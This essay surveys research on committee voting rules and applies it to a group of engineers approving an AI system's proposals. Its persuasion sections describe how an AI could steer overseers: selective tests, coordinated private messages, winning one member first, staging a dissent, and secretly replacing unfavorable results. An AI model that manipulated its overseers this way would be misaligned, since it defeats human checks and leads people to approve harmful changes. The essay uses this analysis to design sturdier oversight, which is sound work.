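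On conflicts of interest, they also conclude that requiring people to declare their leanings before discussion can discourage them from sharing what they know, because honest disclosure under majority rule depended on the engineers not knowing one another's standards. Members of a small team that has worked together for years will know each other's leanings even if no one declares them.

The theorem rules out full disclosure, but Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open how much partial disclosure each rule would produce and which rule would then lead to better decisions. They also assume that nobody can check what others report, but engineers often can. A colleague can rerun a test, so a favorable result is hard to invent. A lenient engineer who has found a minor bug can much more easily keep quiet about it, and she can still use her veto if her silence turns out to have hidden too much.

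### Voting about jars of balls

Experimenters have tested these models with games that typically use two jars, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The experimenter secretly picks a jar, and each participant privately draws a ball from it. The group then votes on which jar was picked, and everyone earns more if the group is right. If the rule requires a unanimous vote for red, the group's decision is blue unless everyone votes red.

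Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran such games with groups of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without a straw vote. Each ball was a 70% accurate signal. For a unanimous group without a straw vote, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula gives a 31% chance of approving against one's own signal in a group of three and a 65% chance in a group of six. The participants did so a little more than a third of the time in groups of three and a little less than half the time in groups of six, so group size affected them less than the formula predicted.

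Contrary to the theory, that shortfall meant that wrongful convictions fell as unanimous groups grew, and that groups of six convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Six people who each vote to approve despite an unfavorable signal 65% of the time would approve about 19% of bad proposals. At 48%, they would approve about 7%, because all six have to make the mistake together. When the participants had a straw vote, they revealed much of their information, though less than Coughlan's model implies, as Gerardi and Yariv note.

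Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine exchange typed messages freely before voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members had the same interests in some groups and conflicting interests in others. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and the groups decided better under every rule. Participants mostly revealed the colors of the balls they had drawn, and their messages predicted the group's choice well.

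This is good news for unanimity, and a little surprising, because under Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem some members of the groups with conflicting interests had reason to lie. Perhaps they didn't notice the opportunity, disliked lying, or thought the sums at stake were too small to be worth it. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch has a stronger motive to lie and more time to notice the opportunity.

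### A separate vote for a veto

Under unanimity, a member cannot express a mild doubt without blocking the proposal. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested a rule that lets members do so, called majority rule with veto power. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. The proposal passes if more members vote yes than no and nobody vetoes it.

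The advantage arises because members can reproduce majority rule by never using the veto, or unanimity by voting only yes or veto. If they all want the same result, they can copy whichever strategy works best under either rule, and nobody has a reason to depart from the best strategy available. But the bad equilibrium of the unanimity rule also survives, because one member who switches from yes to no changes nothing if nobody else votes no.

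Bouton and colleagues compared the rules in games without discussion. When red and blue balls were equally informative, groups with a veto did as well as groups under majority rule. They made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity, almost entirely because they rejected fewer good proposals. In a second version, a single red ball was strong enough evidence to justify rejecting the proposal. The veto rule and unanimity then did about equally well, and both did far better than majority rule. The veto was therefore useful whether or not one person's evidence was enough to justify rejection.

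Suppose, for example, that each of the five engineers has a general impression of a proposal that is right 80% of the time and, if the proposal is bad, also has an independent 30% chance of finding proof of a serious flaw. If they vote on their impressions and veto only when they have proof, the group approves about 1% of bad proposals, down from 5.8% under plain majority rule, and still approves 94% of good ones.

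Bouton and colleagues also tested a rule with the same three options relabelled as yes, abstain and no. A single no blocked the proposal, and abstaining had the effect that voting no had before. The new labels affected how the groups fared, even though the rule was strategically the same. Someone with a mild doubt is likely to choose "no" because it sounds like the natural way to express one, and so blocks the proposal by accident. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018), a later theoretical paper, argued more generally that majority rules with a veto are better than the usual forms of unanimity. The case is strongest where members want the same thing, because an engineer who wants to protect her own module can veto under either rule.

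### Evidence without stated probabilities

Participants in a jar game know exactly how reliable each ball is, which may prompt them to think about probabilities. Overseers seldom know how often their colleagues are right. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) replaced the jar with a problem that people could get wrong. The study put 228 students at German universities into groups of six. One member proposed an answer, and the other five had five minutes to check it. They then voted, without talking, on whether to approve it. Each voter earned €5 if the group accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, and €2 otherwise.

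Some groups had to multiply 85,877 by 97,879 and add up the digits of the result. Others got a logic puzzle about which facts to check to test a rule, a kind that many people get wrong in the same way. Across both problems, voters approved 58% of the time under unanimity and 38% under majority rule. This difference is consistent with strategic voting, but the experiment cannot show why people approved. Someone who didn't want to be the only obstacle would also approve more often under unanimity, even on a secret ballot.

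The extra approvals did not help correct answers pass. The unanimous groups rejected all seven correct answers put to them, while the majority groups accepted two of eight. On the logic puzzle, three of the seven wrong answers won unanimous approval and none of the three correct ones did. These numbers are far too small to establish a rate, and Li and Suzuki did not design the experiment to compare group decisions. Still, the puzzle results are an example of a shared error winning a unanimous vote.

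Voters' confidence predicted correct votes better on the arithmetic problem than on the logic puzzle. Under unanimity, a one-step rise on a four-step confidence scale was associated with a 15-point rise in the chance of a correct vote on the arithmetic problem and a 3-point rise on the logic puzzle, which could easily be chance. People who run out of time on a multiplication know they haven't finished, but someone who falls for a logic puzzle has no such warning. A subtle flaw in an AI system's argument is probably more like the puzzle than the multiplication.

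### Whether members bother to find out

A unanimity rule may give voters less reason to make the effort of checking a proposal. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, an engineer with an unfavorable signal is indifferent between approving and refusing, so she would do just as well by approving every proposal without checking it. If checking takes an afternoon, she has a reason to skip it and rely on her colleagues, and each of them has the same reason to skip it.

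*Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decision* (Elbittar et al., 2014) tested how the voting rule affects information gathering by making participants pay for evidence. As the theory implies, participants bought evidence more often under majority rule than under unanimity. Many also voted without buying any, which the theory does not predict. When communication is free, differences between voting rules disappear. In experiments that charged people to communicate, these differences returned, and communication stayed high only under unanimity. A unanimity rule may therefore lead people to gather less evidence on their own but talk more.

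Li and Suzuki found no such loss of effort. Their voters spent an average of 229 seconds on the problem under unanimity and 221 under majority rule, a difference that could be due to chance. But these voters had only one problem to solve and nothing else to do for five minutes. Engineers who review AI proposals all day have other work waiting, so the experiments in which voters paid for evidence are probably closer to their situation.

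### From colored balls to overseers

The laboratory games give clear evidence that the voting rule changes how people vote. Participants approved more readily when approval had to be unanimous, even though they had no boss, no reputation to protect and no advocate pressing them. Any estimate of a unanimity rule's safety that simply multiplies individual error rates is therefore too optimistic. The games are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among overseers, because it varied with group size, the chance to talk and even the labels on the ballot.

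The engineers could also cast the same votes without using any game theory. An engineer who thinks "the others must have checked this" is making the pivotal voter's inference without asking whether they did. The company can test that assumption by having each engineer record what she examined and concluded before she learns the others' views. These records would reveal much of the information that Coughlan's straw vote would, though a lenient engineer could still leave out a doubt.

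A jar game also gives each participant a separate ball, whereas the engineers may all be judging the same explanation from the AI system. Sharing evidence in this way weakens the inference that strategic voting depends on. If the engineers' judgments have a latent correlation of 0.5, a proposal that four of them approve and the fifth doubts is only about 82% likely to be good, compared with 98.5% if their judgments were independent. A doubting engineer who requires 90% confidence should therefore refuse, but she will approve if she treats her colleagues' votes as independent.

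## Models of a persuader facing the whole group

In the jar games, chance determined what each voter saw. An AI system that recommends a change may also choose which tests to run, and so decide what evidence the overseers see. Economists study this situation with models of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a persuader chooses what evidence to produce. The audience knows that the persuader chose the evidence to win them over, and draws correct conclusions from it.

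*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report its full outcome. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only half of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce only 30 convictions.

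An AI system could do the same by choosing tests that every good proposal passes and that some bad ones pass too. If 30% of proposals are good and an overseer requires confidence q before she approves, the largest share of bad proposals that the persuader can get past her is

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1 − q) / q

as long as q is above 0.3. At or below that level, she would approve without seeing any evidence.

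### The strictest member sets the limit

Consider three overseers who approve at confidence 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 and who all see the same evidence. The persuader designs the tests for the most skeptical person whose vote it needs:

| Votes needed, out of three | Confidence the persuader must produce | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 100% |
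| 2 (majority) | 0.6 | 29% | 100% |
| 3 (unanimity) | 0.75 | 14% | 100% |

Unanimity halves the wrongful approvals here, but only because one member is stricter than the others. If all three required a confidence of 0.5, the persuader could get 43% of bad proposals past either rule, the same share as with a single overseer, and adding more overseers with that standard would not help.

The strictest member gains nothing from the persuader's tests. Her required confidence of 0.75 means she considers a wrongful approval three times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If the group refused everything, it would wrongly refuse 30 good proposals in every 100. With the persuader's tests, it approves all 30 but also approves 10 bad ones, which she considers just as harmful as refusing the 30 good ones. Her two colleagues gain because they consider those 10 approvals less harmful. A company with a stricter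 standard than any of its overseers would be better off if the group refused everything.

An overseer does better if she has evidence that the persuader doesn't control. Suppose a single overseer with a standard of 0.5 also runs her own check, which is right 80% of the time. The persuader knows about the check and redesigns its tests accordingly. At best, it can then get about 24% of bad proposals approved, down from 43%, and about 89% of good ones.

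### Different evidence for each member

An AI system can also talk to each overseer separately. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) found that under unanimity this gives the persuader no advantage over showing everyone the same evidence. A member's vote matters only if everyone else approves, so each member already votes on the assumption that the others received favorable evidence. When the members agree about what makes a proposal good, the persuader does exactly as well as if the strictest member decided alone. The 14% limit in the example therefore still holds, in whatever order the members vote.

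The protection can disappear under any rule that requires less than unanimity. Bardhi and Guo proved that a persuader who coordinates its private messages can then make approval practically certain. For example, if three overseers decide by majority, the persuader could send each a private recommendation. Whether the proposal is good or bad, it tells all three to approve 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it tells exactly two to approve if the proposal is good and only one if it is bad.

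If the persuader tells an overseer to approve, she can work out that her vote matters only if exactly one colleague received the same advice. That happens only when the proposal is good, so she approves, however strict she is. If the persuader tells her to refuse, she can work out in the same way that her vote matters only when the proposal is bad. Everyone therefore follows the advice, and 99% of bad proposals pass.

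The trick works only on people who reason about when their votes are pivotal. An overseer who simply used the advice she received to estimate the chance that the proposal was good would put it at about 30% and refuse. The trick also fails if the overseers compare messages and act on what they learn, since three recommendations to approve are almost no evidence that the proposal is good. But Bardhi and Guo point out that talking does not guarantee that the trick fails, because there is also an equilibrium in which members talk and still vote according to their private messages. They see the result as a reason to require unanimity where a persuader speaks to members in private and can draw on evidence about every aspect of the project.

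Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a persuader does no better in private than in public and may do worse. Bardhi and Guo's results suggest a reason for the difference. If the members agree about what makes a proposal good and the persuader must draw each private message independently, it can't coordinate the messages and so can't guarantee approval. A single AI system that talks to every member could easily coordinate its messages.

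### Members who approve without useful information

In the models so far, the overseers all care about the same thing. Bardhi and Guo also consider members who each care about a different aspect of a project and receive evidence only about that aspect. One overseer might be responsible for security, another for reliability and a third for cost.

In one example, all three aspects are good in 24% of cases, all three are bad in 72%, and the rest are mixed. The members require confidence of 96.9%, 96.8% and 96%. These standards are nearly the same, but the persuader's best plan is to treat the three members very differently. When the strictest member's aspect is bad, she receives a recommendation to approve only 0.3% of the time. The second member receives one 52% of the time when hers is bad, and the third receives one every time, so she learns nothing from it. She approves anyway, because her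 colleagues' approval makes it likely that her own aspect is good too.

Bardhi and Guo call members like the first "information guards". The persuader gives such a member better evidence than it needs to win her vote, because her approval then reassures the others. In another example, it tells the strictest member the exact truth about her aspect. The members who approve without useful information can reasonably do so, because their colleagues' approval makes agreeing, on average, no worse for them than refusing. But a company that treats three signatures as three separate checks will overestimate how much checking took place.

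In this model, adding a member never helps the persuader. That conclusion depends on evidence being free to read.

### Convincing one member first

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies a sponsor who wins over one member so that her support will sway the others, a process called a "persuasion cascade". The sponsor has a report that shows any member who studies it whether the project is good for her. The sponsor cannot falsify the report but can choose who gets it. Studying it takes effort, so members who are nearly sure of their answer won't study it.

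Suppose a good proposal is worth 1 to an engineer, a bad one is worth −1, and studying the report subtracts 0.25. She is willing to approve without reading if she thinks the proposal is at least 50% likely to be good for her, but she prefers to study the report if she puts the chance between 25% and 75%. Below 25%, she refuses without reading it, and *Consensus Building* calls people like her "hard-core opponents".

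Now suppose two engineers must both approve a proposal. The first thinks there is a 30% chance that it is good for her, and the second puts her own chance at 20%. Their interests overlap, and there is an 18% chance that it is good for both. On her own, the second engineer would refuse to read the report, and the proposal would fail. The sponsor therefore gives the report to the first engineer, who studies it and approves if the proposal is good for her. Her approval raises the second engineer's estimate from 20% to 60% (0.18 ÷ 0.30), and the second engineer approves without reading the report.

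Adding a person with a veto has helped the sponsor, because the proposal now has a 30% chance of passing and had none when the second engineer decided alone. The second engineer also gains on average, but 40% of the proposals that pass this way are bad for her. Her veto still matters because it forces the sponsor to find a colleague whose approval she trusts, but she does not check the proposal herself.

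Under unanimity, the sponsor does better, and communicates less with the committee, the more the members' interests coincide. This is a problem for a team whose members share a product and a deadline, because one person's approval will do much to persuade the others. *Consensus Building* also finds that the sponsor can sometimes gain by leaving each member unsure whether the others already agree. A company can prevent some of this by giving every overseer the full report, though it cannot easily ensure that they read it carefully.

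### Whether the persuader must keep to its evidence

The results of Kamenica and Gentzkow, Wang, and Bardhi and Guo all assume that the persuader picks the test first and cannot distort or hide the result. The figures of 14%, 29% and 43% depend on this assumption. It holds for an AI system whose company fixes the tests in advance and publishes every result automatically, but not for one that can run twenty tests and report only the best.

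Caillaud and Tirole rely on a different restriction, that the report cannot mislead anyone who studies it. They work out the most the sponsor could achieve by committing to a whole procedure, then show that it can achieve the same by simple means.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* loosens the first assumption. With some probability, the persuader can replace the official result with any message, and the audience cannot tell when this happens. In the three-overseer example, if the persuader can do this more than 14% of the time, a favorable result can never give the strictest member the 75% confidence she needs, so she refuses every proposal, including the good ones. For a member who requires only 50%, the limit is 43%. Below these limits, the persuader can offset the audience's suspicion by choosing a stricter official test, and just as many bad proposals pass as before.

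Overseers who know how far they can trust the results are therefore no more likely to approve bad proposals when the persuader can cheat. But if they wrongly believe the persuader has to report results honestly, and it secretly replaces every unfavorable result, all the bad proposals pass under any voting rule, including unanimity.

### What a unanimous vote proves

In the Sanhedrin, the high court of Talmudic law, twenty-three judges heard a capital case. A majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of two, according to the translation in *Tractate Sanhedrin* (Danby, 1919). However, if all the judges voted to convict, the defendant went free.

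The Talmud's explanation, translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, is that the court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of a reason to acquit. If every judge already favored conviction, nobody was likely to find one. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* proposes another rationale. A ruler who controls a court can easily make all the judges agree, so unanimity may be a sign that they were not free to disagree. Dewan is analyzing the rule's logic and makes no claim about how real trials went.

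In Dewan's model, a court of n judges is free with probability 1 − λ. Each judge in a free court votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others. With probability λ (lambda), something makes every judge vote to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If k judges vote to convict and k is less than n, the court must be free, and that vote is

(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. For a unanimous vote, this likelihood ratio is

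[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ]

As λ rises toward 1, the ratio falls toward 1, at which point the vote is no evidence at all.

Dewan does not apply these formulas to AI oversight, but they carry over directly if approving a proposal takes the place of convicting a defendant. For the five engineers, λ is the chance that something moved all of them to approve regardless of the truth, such as a brilliant but misleading explanation or a manager's announcement. With p at 0.8, the formulas give these likelihood ratios in favor of "good":

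| Chance that something moved all five | Ratio for a 5–0 vote | Ratio for a 4–1 vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 249 | 64 |
| 1% | 32 | 64 |
| 5% | 7 | 64 |
| 10% | 4 | 64 |

The unanimous vote loses its value quickly because five independent mistakes are very rare. Out of 100,000 bad proposals, about 32 would win all five votes if the engineers were always free of any common influence. If a common influence leads all five to approve in 5% of cases, it adds 5,000 more and accounts for nearly every unanimous approval of a bad proposal. At 10%, a 5–0 vote is slightly weaker evidence than a 3–2 vote, which favors "good" by 4 to 1.

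The order of the 5–0 and 4–1 votes reverses once the chance passes about 0.5%. Li and Hai's example of the same reversal required errors that were strongly correlated on bad proposals, but here a rare event is enough. The threshold is lower for larger groups. It is about 14% with three engineers and less than one in 100,000 with nine.

A company should act on a vote only if the ratio exceeds κ, which combines how common bad proposals are with the relative harm of the two errors. If the chance of a common influence is 0.1%, requiring unanimity is the best policy for κ between 64 and 249. If the chance is 5%, requiring unanimity is never best. The best policy at that chance is the Sanhedrin's rule for κ between 7 and 64, under which the company would act on a 4–1 vote and refuse a 5–0 one. For κ above 64, the best policy is to refuse every proposal.

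Few companies would want to copy that rule, and Dewan's argument about how many correct convictions it loses explains why it suits a small group badly. If each of 23 judges is right 80% of the time, a free court votes unanimously to convict only 0.6% of guilty defendants, so the rule loses few correct convictions. Five free engineers who are equally accurate unanimously approve 33% of good proposals, and the rule would reject all of those. The company would do better to treat a unanimous vote as a reason to find out how the engineers came to agree.

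The ratios also hold only if the influence is unrelated to the truth. If an AI system argues well mostly when it is right, it will sway all five engineers toward good proposals more often than toward bad ones. Dewan shows that the reversal can still occur when the influence favors good proposals to some extent. For five engineers, if the influence moves all of them on 5% of good proposals, a 5–0 vote is still the weaker evidence unless the influence moves all of them at least nine times as often on good proposals as on bad ones.

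### Letting junior members vote first

The Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first in capital cases, so that the senior judges would not sway them. Dewan models the opposite order, in which the most senior judge votes first and there is some chance that all the others copy that vote. If this chance is 10% for the five engineers, they unanimously approve 2% of bad proposals instead of 0.03%, and a 5–0 vote is only 18 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. This happens even though no outsider has tried to influence them and the senior engineer is as accurate as the others.

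Letting juniors go first prevents this kind of copying. It also means a persuader can't convince only the senior engineer and rely on the rest to follow. However, it doesn't protect the group from an explanation that all five read before voting.

Speaking from junior to senior has a drawback too. Dewan cites a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which this order is not always best, because an expert who speaks late may echo a less able colleague who spoke early. Having everyone write down an opinion before anyone speaks avoids both problems. Bardhi and Guo's finding that order makes no difference under unanimity does not conflict with Dewan's, because the members in their model never copy a colleague out of deference.

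### Staged dissent

One objection to Dewan's argument is that a clever persuader would arrange for somebody to disagree. Rulers who pack a court often leave a few opponents on it, and Dewan accepts that his model does not cover a ruler who is content with a reliable majority.

If a persuader sometimes leaves one engineer unconvinced on purpose, a 4–1 vote also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a common influence affects 5% of cases and, in a tenth of those, produces a 4–1 vote instead of a unanimous one. A 4–1 vote then favors "good" by about 36 to 1, and a 5–0 vote by about 8 to 1. If half of the manipulated votes include a dissent, both ratios are about 13 to 1. If all of them do, the ratio for a 5–0 vote returns to 1,024 to 1 and the ratio for a 4–1 vote falls to about 8 to 1. A company that announced it trusted split votes more would give persuaders a reason to leave one engineer unconvinced.

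Dewan replies that the Sanhedrin made dissent expensive to fake. Scribes wrote down each judge's reasons, and the case stayed open overnight, so a false dissenter had to defend an opinion in public and had time to confess. Large courts also made bribery more expensive. In one example, bribing a judge costs 1, staging a credible dissent costs 2 more, and a conviction is worth 10 to the briber. A court of nine judges is just large enough to make the bribery unprofitable.

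Neither defense works as well against an AI persuader. Writing a fifth tailored message takes about as little computation as writing the first, so adding overseers hardly adds to its work. It also doesn't need to recruit a false dissenter, because it can give one engineer a weaker argument, and she will object sincerely and give honest reasons.

Honest voters may also stage a dissent. In a blog post for the *Times of Israel*, Feldman writes that the biblical commentator known as the Ohr HaChaim asks whether a judge who is convinced of a defendant's guilt, and sees that all the others are too, may vote to acquit so that the conviction stands. In Dewan's model, a strategic judge who votes last and wants a conviction does this.

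Under an ordinary unanimity rule, nobody has a reason to stage a dissent, because a single no vote defeats the proposal. But every approval is a 5–0 vote, so nobody can tell from the count whether the engineers reached the same conclusion separately or were all persuaded by the same explanation.

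## Mock jury experiments that varied the decision rule

Researchers have to watch a group deliberate to learn how it reaches a unanimous vote, but real juries deliberate in secret. MacCoun observed in *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making* (1989) that policymakers have therefore settled important questions about jury trials on untested intuitions. Psychologists instead study mock juries, groups of volunteers who read, hear or watch a simulated trial and then try to agree on a verdict.

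Experimenters test decision rules by giving every mock jury the same trial and randomly assigning each jury a rule, such as unanimity or eight votes out of twelve. The juries otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the rule. Real trials don't allow this comparison because no two juries hear the same case. Experimenters can also ask each juror for a private verdict beforehand to see whose votes the discussion changed.

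### The dispute in the Supreme Court

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions in 1972 prompted many of these experiments. In *Johnson v. Louisiana*, the Court upheld a robbery conviction based on a jury vote of nine to three. In the companion case, *Apodaca v. Oregon*, it upheld convictions based on jury votes of eleven to one and ten to two.

*Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) describes the justices' competing predictions about how jurors behave. Justice White, writing for the majority, expected most jurors to keep listening until the dissenters' arguments no longer had any effect. A dissenter with a good argument would either get an answer or win over enough jurors to prevent a conviction. He therefore expected that dropping unanimity would change little except to modestly reduce the number of hung juries.

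The dissenting justices expected a majority to stop deliberating as soon as it had enough votes, or to offer the minority only "polite and academic conversation". Justice Powell, who voted with White, thought that requiring unanimity also did harm, because it let one bribed or irrational juror hang a jury and pushed jurors into compromises that none of them believed in.

A company choosing a rule for the five engineers faces the same question. It loses little by requiring four votes instead of five if White was right that a majority will hear out a dissenter anyway. But if the dissenting justices were right, four engineers will stop listening to the fifth once they agree.

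The justices had very little evidence, and both sides cited the same study of real trials. The Court reversed itself in 2020 and required unanimity for serious crimes in state courts. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Unanimous Verdicts Required In State Criminal Trials* (2020), the majority said that the rules in Louisiana and Oregon had let white jurors make the votes of a few African American jurors meaningless.

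### The first experiments

Davis, Kerr and colleagues (1975), in *The decision processes of 6- and 12-person mock juries*, had 720 college students listen to a simulated rape trial. The students deliberated in juries of six or twelve, under either a unanimity rule or a two-thirds majority rule. The rule had no significant effect on their verdicts.

This seems to support White, but *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) points out that the verdicts hardly varied. An experiment in which nearly every jury reaches the same verdict can't show what the rule does in a close case. But juries that needed only two-thirds of the votes did finish sooner and take fewer polls. In Charlan Nemeth's 1977 experiment, juries that had to be unanimous also deliberated longer, and they deadlocked more often.

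Devine and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. Eleven tested decision rules, mostly by comparing unanimity with a two-thirds or five-sixths majority. Juries that did not have to be unanimous generally took less time, hung less often and tended to stop deliberating once they had enough votes. Jurors who had to be unanimous tended to be more satisfied and more confident that their verdict was right. In one of these experiments, unanimous juries also showed more emotion, disagreed more and shared more information.

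Devine and colleagues conclude that the decision rule has real but small effects, which may appear consistently only when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong. For the engineers, this would mean that the rule hardly matters when a proposal is plainly good or plainly bad.

Changing the decision rule has much smaller effects than it would if jurors voted independently, since twelve people who voted without talking would seldom all agree. Most mock juries required to be unanimous reach a verdict, so discussion must lead most of the initial dissenters to change their votes.

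### A murder trial shown to 69 juries

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington studied that process in detail in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They recruited people on jury duty in three Massachusetts counties. *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) reports that 75% to 85% of those asked volunteered. The 828 jurors formed 69 juries of twelve and watched a three-hour film that re-enacted a real murder trial.

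The defendant had stabbed a man in a fight outside a bar. He testified that he had acted in self-defense after the man attacked him with a razor, but the medical examiner had found a closed razor in the dead man's pocket. The juries could convict the defendant of first-degree murder (with premeditation), second-degree murder (with malice but without premeditation) or manslaughter, or they could acquit him. Twenty-three juries had to be unanimous, 23 needed ten votes, and 23 needed eight. Juries that had not finished by the end of the day had to come back the next day.

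The main differences, as Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, reports them, were these:

| | Unanimity (23 juries) | Ten or eight votes (46 juries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hung juries | 3 | 1 |
| Verdicts of first-degree murder | 0 | 6 |
| Juries that began with at least four members for first-degree murder | 5 | 11 |
| Those that went on to return that verdict | 0 | 4 |

Legal experts who reviewed the trial thought that second-degree murder was the correct verdict. Across all three rules, 56% of verdicts agreed with them, and this share differed little between rules. The experts thought the evidence could not support first-degree murder. Six juries chose it, all under rules that did not require unanimity, and all six had made serious and persistent mistakes about the judge's definitions.

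A first-degree murder verdict is the closest counterpart here to a wrongful approval, so this result favors unanimity, but the numbers are small. If the rule made no difference, all six of these verdicts would fall among the 46 non-unanimous juries about 8% of the time, and at least three of the four hung juries would fall in the unanimous group about 10% of the time.

The recordings of the deliberations are stronger evidence. In the unanimous juries, more than a quarter of the requests for further instructions came after the largest faction had reached eight members, as did a quarter of the occasions when jurors corrected a mistake aloud and a third of the discussion of reasonable doubt. A jury that needed only eight votes could have stopped before any of this. In over 30% of the unanimous juries, the final verdict differed from the one the faction of eight had favored.

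These findings support the dissenting justices. They also suggest that requiring a fifth vote could help the engineers. If four of them agree because they have misread a test result, they will have to keep talking, and someone may notice the mistake.

Members of small factions spoke more when their jury had to be unanimous. Juries under the other two rules argued more combatively. The researchers thought this might be because a majority that needs only eight votes can antagonize everyone else and still reach a verdict. These results count against the worry that a unanimity rule directs all the group's impatience at the lone skeptic. But speaking more does not guarantee influence. *Active Minorities and Social Influence* (Russ, 1987) found that unanimity helped a dissenter most when the dissenter's position was already close to the majority's.

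Unanimity may have looked better in this trial than it would in a vote on an AI system's advice, because the verdict that the experts preferred was in the middle of a range from lenient to severe. Jurors divided between first-degree murder and manslaughter could compromise on second-degree murder, so a rule that encouraged compromise also led toward the experts' answer. Engineers who can only approve or refuse have no middle option. The company could give them one by allowing amendments, such as running the new fraud-screening module on 1% of payments for a month.

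Saltzburg admired the study but thought its authors might sometimes have shown less than they believed. All of their data come from reactions to a single trial, so the results could depend on that trial's evidence and verdict options.

### Discussing the evidence or the verdict

Hastie and colleagues also noticed that juries deliberated in two ways. In *verdict-driven* deliberation, jurors vote early, and each side then collects facts that support its verdict. In *evidence-driven* deliberation, jurors postpone the vote and first try to agree on what happened. They review the evidence without arguing for one verdict, then decide which verdict fits the story they have put together. Of the 69 juries, 28% were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven and the rest mixed the two.

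The researchers preferred the evidence-driven style. Verdict-driven juries were more hurried, connected the testimony to the law less carefully and judged the evidence in a more piecemeal way. They were somewhat more common when unanimity was not required. Summarizing this research, Diamond and colleagues write that juries under non-unanimous rules are more likely to hold a formal ballot in the first ten minutes and to keep voting until they have a verdict.

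This suggests that unanimity might improve a decision by discouraging early votes, since a group has less reason to hold a vote that cannot settle the matter. But Hastie's juries chose their own style, so the difference in quality may have had other causes. For instance, a jury whose members strongly disagree from the start may be more likely to split into camps whatever procedure it follows.

Tatsuya Kameda avoided this problem in a 1991 experiment by telling mock juries in a civil case which procedure to use. The procedure changed how often they found the defendant liable, and the direction of the change depended on whether the law required both of two conditions for liability or only one. How a group organizes its discussion can therefore affect its decision even when the evidence stays the same. However, Kameda's juries had very little time to deliberate.

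The order in which people vote in an early poll can also change their minds. In a 1988 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, James Davis and others studied six-person juries that were evenly split. When the three jurors who favored conviction voted first, the next juror, who had favored acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as jurors who all voted at once. This happened when the poll came before any discussion, but not when it came five minutes in. Juries acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors who favored acquittal voted first, and 61% of the time when those who favored conviction voted first.

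The engineers are likely to be verdict-driven because the AI system's recommendation gives them a verdict before they start talking. They could instead agree on what the tests showed and what might go wrong before discussing whether to approve. The company can require this under any voting rule. Hastie's team similarly recommended that judges tell jurors to start with the evidence and avoid early or frequent votes.

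The engineers can still write down private opinions before they meet. All of Hastie's jurors did so, and a third of their juries then deliberated in the evidence-driven way.

### The Scottish study

A Scottish criminal jury has fifteen members, decides by simple majority and chooses among three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) compared these arrangements with juries of twelve, juries with only two verdicts, and juries that had to be unanimous or nearly so. It used 64 mock juries with more than 800 members in all. Half of the juries considered an assault case and half a rape case, and each had up to 90 minutes to deliberate.

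All three features appeared to influence which verdicts jurors favored. The decision rule also affected how long they talked, with juries seeking unanimity averaging 54 minutes and simple-majority juries 37. But the rule had no significant effect on how many aspects of the evidence juries raised or on whether they discussed the main legal tests.

The researchers then examined the ten unanimity juries that had deliberated longest. Some were disorganized, and some had split into entrenched camps at the start. In others, jurors gradually changed their positions until the group could return a verdict. Jurors in deeply divided groups sometimes became frustrated at having to continue when they saw no prospect of agreement.

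This is a more cautious account than the one in *Inside the Jury*. The Scottish researchers also counted misunderstandings of the law. In 14 juries, somebody said that the accused had to prove his innocence, and another juror objected in only eight of them. In 14 of the assault juries, somebody said that self-defense was no defense to the charge, and others objected in ten. Requiring unanimity did not significantly change how often jurors made these mistakes or challenged them.

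The two studies measured different things, however. The Scottish count recorded only whether a jury raised an issue, so a passing remark counted as much as ten minutes of careful argument. Hastie's team classified every remark and could see when the corrections occurred during deliberation. Unanimity may still make people examine the same issues more carefully, but a long meeting does not prove that it has.

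The decision rule affected how involved jurors felt more than how much they visibly took part. Observers saw no significant difference in jurors' contributions under unanimity and simple majority. However, 92% of jurors in unanimity juries agreed that they had felt fully involved in the decision, compared with 86% under simple majority. They also rated their own influence over the verdict slightly higher, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1.

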